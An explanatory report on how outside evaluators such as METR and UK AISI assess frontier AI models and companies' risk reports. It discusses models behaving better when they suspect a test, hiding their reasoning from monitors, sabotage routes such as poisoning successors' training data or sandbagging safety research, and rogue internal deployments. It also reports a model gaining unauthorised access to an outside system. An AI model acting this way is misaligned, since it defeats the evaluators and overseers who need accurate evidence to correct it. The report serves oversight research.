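Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 3% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 96% of an evaluator's scenarios as possible tests, it will misbehave in only 0.04 × 3% = 0.12% of all the scenarios. An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios then has an 89% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never classifies ordinary use as a possible test, its users will encounter misbehaviour 25 times as often as the evaluator did.

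The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. The effect could even go the other way, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do things in it that it wouldn't do to a real person. So evaluators need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

Anthropic has measured part of this. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of a test was connected to something it did. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough for awareness to count as shaping a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives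 little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model's alignment scores are too good, too bad or about right. It also can't be compared directly with the UK institute's 96%, which comes from different scenarios and counts the mere thought of a test.

Evaluators can respond by making their scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a setup that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and none of the four models they tested could reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. But in its later work on Mythos Preview, UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, though they may not do this without being asked.

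Another response is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as METR did with GPT-5. This works only if the model writes its suspicion down. According to a forum review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a Mythos model behaved as if it knew it was being tested, but its reasoning showed no trace of this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on UK AISI's pre-release tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

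The most direct way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, run the same scenario again and compare the behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) notes that testers used this kind of steering on Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to do the same. It warns that without this access, they may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Companies rarely give invited evaluators such access.

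According to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not meaningfully assess its alignment. Apollo had only a short time with the model before its release in February 2026 and gave no formal assessment. That was the right decision, because a clean result would have looked like reassurance. But Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, so an evaluator's refusal to give a verdict does not necessarily stop a launch.

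Some evaluators now doubt that the weeks before a release are the best time to test. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of a single model at its public release. A periodic assessment can cover models that the company uses only internally and draw on records of how they behaved in real work, which looks less like a test to them.

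## Outside reviews of companies' written risk reports

Anthropic periodically assesses its own models in risk reports. Since October 2025, METR has published at least five reviews of these and similar Anthropic documents. In each review, METR judges the document's argument, which it does not need to run the model to do.

A reviewer needs an argument whose steps can be checked one by one, and companies rarely supply one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

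### How METR grades a report

METR first splits the report into its main claims. Anthropic doesn't always mark these, so METR picks the ones it considers central to the argument, sometimes combining several sentences into one claim. It then grades each claim in three ways.

| Dimension | What METR asks | Possible grades |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Does the company explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up ambiguities by sharing more? | Sufficient, significant issues, critical issues |
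| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company's confidence justified? | Sufficient, significant issues, critical issues |
| Agreement | Does METR think that evidence in the report or elsewhere strongly supports the claim? | For example agree, mostly agree, uncertain |

METR also lists each problem it finds and rates its severity:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
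- A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

Under these definitions, an issue's severity depends on whether METR ends up disagreeing with the report's conclusion, and METR may accept a conclusion because of evidence that isn't in the report. If a company argues badly for something METR believes on other grounds, none of the flaws in the argument counts as critical, and a reader who looks only for critical issues will miss them.

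### The pilot on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a misaligned model acts on its own in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the case on every route:

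1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took almost ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5.

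METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure can remove bad intentions from the text without removing them from the model. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later discussed the matter publicly in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the pilot's most valuable result, because the claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning depends partly on how Anthropic trained that reasoning, and nobody could have found the error from the public text.

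METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and "mostly" agreed with the other two, on hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Anthropic's evidence concerned complex tasks, on which a model has to write out its reasoning. Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test, or act on a misaligned motive, without writing anything, and the tests in the report wouldn't necessarily show it. The reviewers still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

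METR also objected to individual steps of the argument. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR rated this omission as significant because the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and current models might conceivably manage such sabotage without any.

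An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that Anthropic's published report addresses many of the problems it had raised. The difference between the counts doesn't show how many issues Anthropic fixed in the report, because METR added new issues between versions and Anthropic resolved some through conversation.

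Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered how extensive they were, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's own disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's advice, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had shared on these points. Readers still can't check the computation estimate, but they know that it exists and that METR has seen it.

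METR had few ways to catch a deliberate falsehood, and a company set on misleading it could probably have done so. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic agreed and put out a call for volunteers, but METR completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify the computation estimates.

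METR's verdict is also inexact. In its summary, METR agrees that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", and later it agrees that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 is "very low". Neither METR nor Anthropic attaches a number to these terms there, although the difference between "low" and "very low" became important in 2026.

### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised 3 March version. METR recommends the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public text, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

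METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It criticised the argument more this time, calling several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect a problem. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, which was also why Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the same model. By March, METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. This made its objection stronger than in the 2025 pilot, when it could say only that the tests might miss something.

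METR said it was more confident in its agreement because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The next review, published in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research in AI or any other field. Anthropic claimed that the risk of such research causing a catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

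Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model fell short. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

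Eleven employees chose that answer and five didn't. Anthropic messaged the five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Anthropic's correspondence with METR showed that this sentence was inaccurate. One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the non-answer as a no. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

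The miscount is small, but even a correct count would have been weak evidence, because an employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up could also move the result only toward lower risk, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the eleven had also misread the question and would otherwise have given a higher estimate, the follow-up would have missed it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and rated the problem as minor.

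The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Employees learned from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model reached ASL-4, which requires stronger safeguards. The table with the main question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model. A sample of 16 is small even for a perfectly worded question. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 15 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

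METR also doubted that people can judge such things about their own work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%. But those programmers overrated AI, whereas METR feared that Anthropic's staff might have underrated it. If the staff had the same bias as the programmers, the survey would err on the side of caution. The trial is a good reason to distrust the answers, but it doesn't show that they were too reassuring.

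The remaining objections were about logic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, without arguing that AI research would become automatable first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument. Anthropic had also tried to rule out only full automation. Progress could accelerate enormously without it, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. By September, Anthropic had changed its threshold so that a dramatic speed-up of AI progress was enough to cross it. That answers the objection, whether or not METR's review prompted the change.

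The grades in METR's updated review show where the argument broke down.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
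| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports will have to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was unsure that one followed from the other. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because there were no credible public reports of the model automating any risky field after months of use. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes and internal monitoring of the pace of progress, also helped, but METR said it was not enough without the outside evidence.

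METR rated none of the issues in this review as critical. It explains that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had been insufficient. The ratings therefore depend partly on what METR knew about the model from outside the report. METR's statement that the evidence in the report is "inadequate to establish" the conclusion is a better guide for a company that wants to know whether its argument holds up.

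METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The original criticises the report as it stood. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" when it describes the improvements that employees had to imagine. METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue, and the updated summary does not criticise how Anthropic presented its evidence.

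Anthropic thus got the better grade before correcting anything. METR limited the damage by publishing both versions and recommending the original. In its 8 May announcement, METR said it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence but didn't confirm that it had. METR promised a further review if the final text differed in a way that affected its opinions.

### Months without an incident

METR's use of Opus 4.6's record after release is reasonable, but the record supports the two conclusions to very different degrees. Take the claim about automated research first, with made-up numbers. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can automate research in some important field. If it could, somebody among its many users would probably show it within three months, so the chance of hearing nothing might be only 10%. If it couldn't, there would be nothing to hear. After three quiet months,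 the reviewer's estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

A model that sabotages its developer's work would try not to be noticed. If there is a 90% chance of hearing nothing even when a model is doing this, the same three months lower a 20% estimate that it is doing so only to about 18%. Quiet months are therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden aims, although they are good evidence that it lacks a conspicuous ability. They are also indirect evidence of a lower sabotage risk, because a model with weak abilities would be less capable of sabotage. METR's March review mentions the lack of dramatic capability demonstrations as well as the lack of incidents.

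In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through use inside the company. Customers' experience also provides little evidence about sabotage by a model with access to Anthropic's own code and training data.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search and found it only in August, after coming across the unsearched transcripts while collecting material for METR. The incident had already happened when METR wrote in March that the model had been in public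 use for weeks without major incidents. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public deployment, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months even in a company's own files. In the 2025 pilot, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence.

The biggest limitation of relying on a record of public use is that no such record exists on the day a model comes out. If METR had delivered its May verdict in February, it would not have had the months of uneventful use to draw on, and by its own account the evidence in the report would probably not have persuaded it. An argument that becomes convincing only after three months of public use can't justify releasing the model in the first place. The record also doesn't carry over to a much stronger model. METR notes that its May review doesn't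 apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed by then.

### A review of the text alone

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic now also distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into a pervasive kind and a kind that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe pervasive misalignment, that the expected harm from the other kinds is low, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of what remained.

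The report's argument against undetected misalignment still relies partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, the kind of evidence METR questioned in both of its sabotage reviews. But Anthropic now acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is trustworthy.

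METR's review of this section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

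A reviewer who has only the text of a report can find a bad inference, but not a false premise that is consistent with the rest of the text. In the 2025 pilot, METR discovered the problem with the training of Opus 4's reasoning only because it asked a question, doubted the answer and asked again. The missing survey answer also came out in correspondence. A reviewer could not have made either discovery from the report alone, and both changed or should have changed what Anthropic published.

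More access also changed the assessment of the August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. It again found the risk low but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time the October review came out. The pilot review appeared about five months after the release of Opus 4. These delays matter more for the verdict on a particular model than for the reasoning, which Anthropic can reuse or repair in the next report.

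### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Outside reviewers had more influence on the tests themselves when OpenAI consulted them before a release. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone could retrain them for harmful purposes and OpenAI could never withdraw them. Before the release, OpenAI estimated the worst case by retraining the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework.

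OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They read a draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data and test setup, and could question the researchers in one-hour sessions. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

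Some of the changes affected the evidence as well as the wording. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, built a new test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated version of a virology test. It also stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have. It rejected a recommendation to drop an existing protocol test from its criteria, saying the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided.

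The count comes from OpenAI, which counted a clarified sentence the same as a new experiment. Still, the public knows less than this about most reviews. METR's reviews of Anthropic describe many changes but give no comparable count of recommendations made and followed.

The gpt-oss reviewers also had the advantage of working before the model's release, when OpenAI could still run missing tests to strengthen its evidence. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after that model's release, so it could only point out what Anthropic should have known in February and fill part of the gap with what had happened since.

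## Evaluators and auditors working inside the companies

Someone who reviews a risk report depends on what the company decided to write down. In 2026, METR began examining companies' internal records directly, first in a pilot with four companies and then in an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic.

### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The assessment was a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026.

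The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the models were improving. METR ran its own tests on the internal models and on public ones, then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which non-public details METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

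METR did not time the pilot to a product launch, so it could include models that the companies had not released.

METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, so the company could presumably have shut it down with a determined effort.

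This conclusion concerns what the agents could have done and does not establish that any of them did it. It also went out of date quickly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Leaving without notice

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

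But any company could leave the pilot without public disclosure until it had approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether others joined and then withdrew because they disliked their private reports.

The exit option probably also influenced how METR treated the companies that stayed. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers learn little about which of the four had the weakest protections.

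METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies. The report is therefore better evidence that the problems it describes exist than that there are no others.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its second project, METR studied whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. The team was at the company between 12 August and 29 October, which amounts to roughly 28 weeks of work for one person, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

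In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists what Anthropic shared:

- metrics from both main stages of training, and the computing power used in each
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of a future model's metrics

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. These dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

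Although METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's data, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so an error in Anthropic's own measurements could have carried over into METR's results. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, by contrast, METR could test the model but saw only a little of the company's data.

### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised the team.

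The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
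| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a company makes about 23 months of progress in a year. But the 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark evidence alone is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate.

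The 1.4 in the last row has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the later jump looks bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading no longer fits the data once the newest internal models are included.

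METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. But all of this concerns tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, and it had the same doubt about Mythos 5.1.

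### Two versions of the August report

During its stay, METR could compare a published risk report with the private version. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and it covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

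The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speed-up behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators as 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

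The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Neither a reader of the public text nor a tester with API access could have found this out.

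According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July version of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR itself said it was plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it.

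The answer depends partly on how one reads the policy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, which is 80% of a doubling if the contributions multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). METR's central estimate therefore falls short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, but it is enough if the pace must double and AI is plausibly the reason. The answer also depends on the baseline, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared the present with an average over 19 months in which Anthropic may have been relatively slow. A faster baseline would make the acceleration look smaller.

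METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic changed its public position within days. In the week of METR's report, it stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic's reference to future models suggests a separate reason.

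### Checking a redacted report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, which is information the companies' own system cards rarely include.

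| Finding | What readers can check | What they have to accept from METR |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled | Public models' benchmark results, the spread of estimates under different assumptions | The internal models' scores, and most of the evidence besides AECI |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | Staff comments and informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| No bottleneck is slowing progress | Very little | The analysis of the bottlenecks |
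| The public August report understated the acceleration | The public wording against the private wording that METR quotes | The context in the rest of the private report |

The last finding is the easiest to check because readers can compare the two wordings themselves. The finding about bottlenecks is the hardest to check, and it may be the most important because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

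Readers can also test whether the published numbers fit together. Cotra's post contains such a test, although Cotra uses it to argue that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Its steps are as follows:

1. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods. On a logarithmic scale, the two growth rates add up.
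2. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose they used to account for a share *s* of the total. To double the total, they must now improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is 3 times if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
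3. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match with 10 is weaker than it looks, because each step allows a wide range and staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But the polls could have counted against a doubling caused mainly by AI, which would have been hard to believe if staff had reported a speed-up of 1.5 times.

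Anthropic's response provides a little more support. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. A company's agreement with its evaluator is usually weak evidence, but it counts for more here because METR had contradicted the company's public report. McCandlish also conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

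When Anthropic releases a model that METR knew only from internal scores, outsiders can run the public benchmarks on it and check whether it falls on METR's trend line. They can't do this for models that stay internal. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

The redacted evidence would probably not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts might have read the same data differently. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

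### Access like an employee's

On 12 September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In it, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable evaluator.

Six days later Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to staff directly. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

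Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic set out more specific terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

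| Organisation | Status in October 2026 | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Employee-like access had begun | METR will publish its risk assessments |
| Accenture | Working with Anthropic as an evaluator | Embedded evaluation, including red-teaming, alignment and safeguards |
| SecureBio | Working with Anthropic as an evaluator | No employee-like access mentioned in the opening announcement |
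| Hugging Face | Early discussions | Nothing agreed |

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better.

METR began the acceleration assessment nine weeks before Anthropic announced employee-like access and finished it two weeks after the announcement. The assessment provides little evidence of what embedded evaluators can find after months inside a company.

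An evaluator who can read internal discussions and talk to staff might find a problem like the one with the training of Opus 4's reasoning without knowing to ask about it. But even employees don't see everything, and access to evidence doesn't guarantee permission to publish it, as Anthropic's right to redact METR's autumn report shows.

Other companies have moved more slowly, at least in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Companies including Anthropic pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but that work can involve much less access than an employee has. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It has also tested the internal systems that Anthropic and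 OpenAI use to monitor their agents. These were separate projects, while embedded evaluation is meant to be continuous.

### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. Companies and journalists sometimes use the word "audit" more loosely, for any outside assessment.

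An audit in this sense covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including a model that pursues the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
- harms that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI

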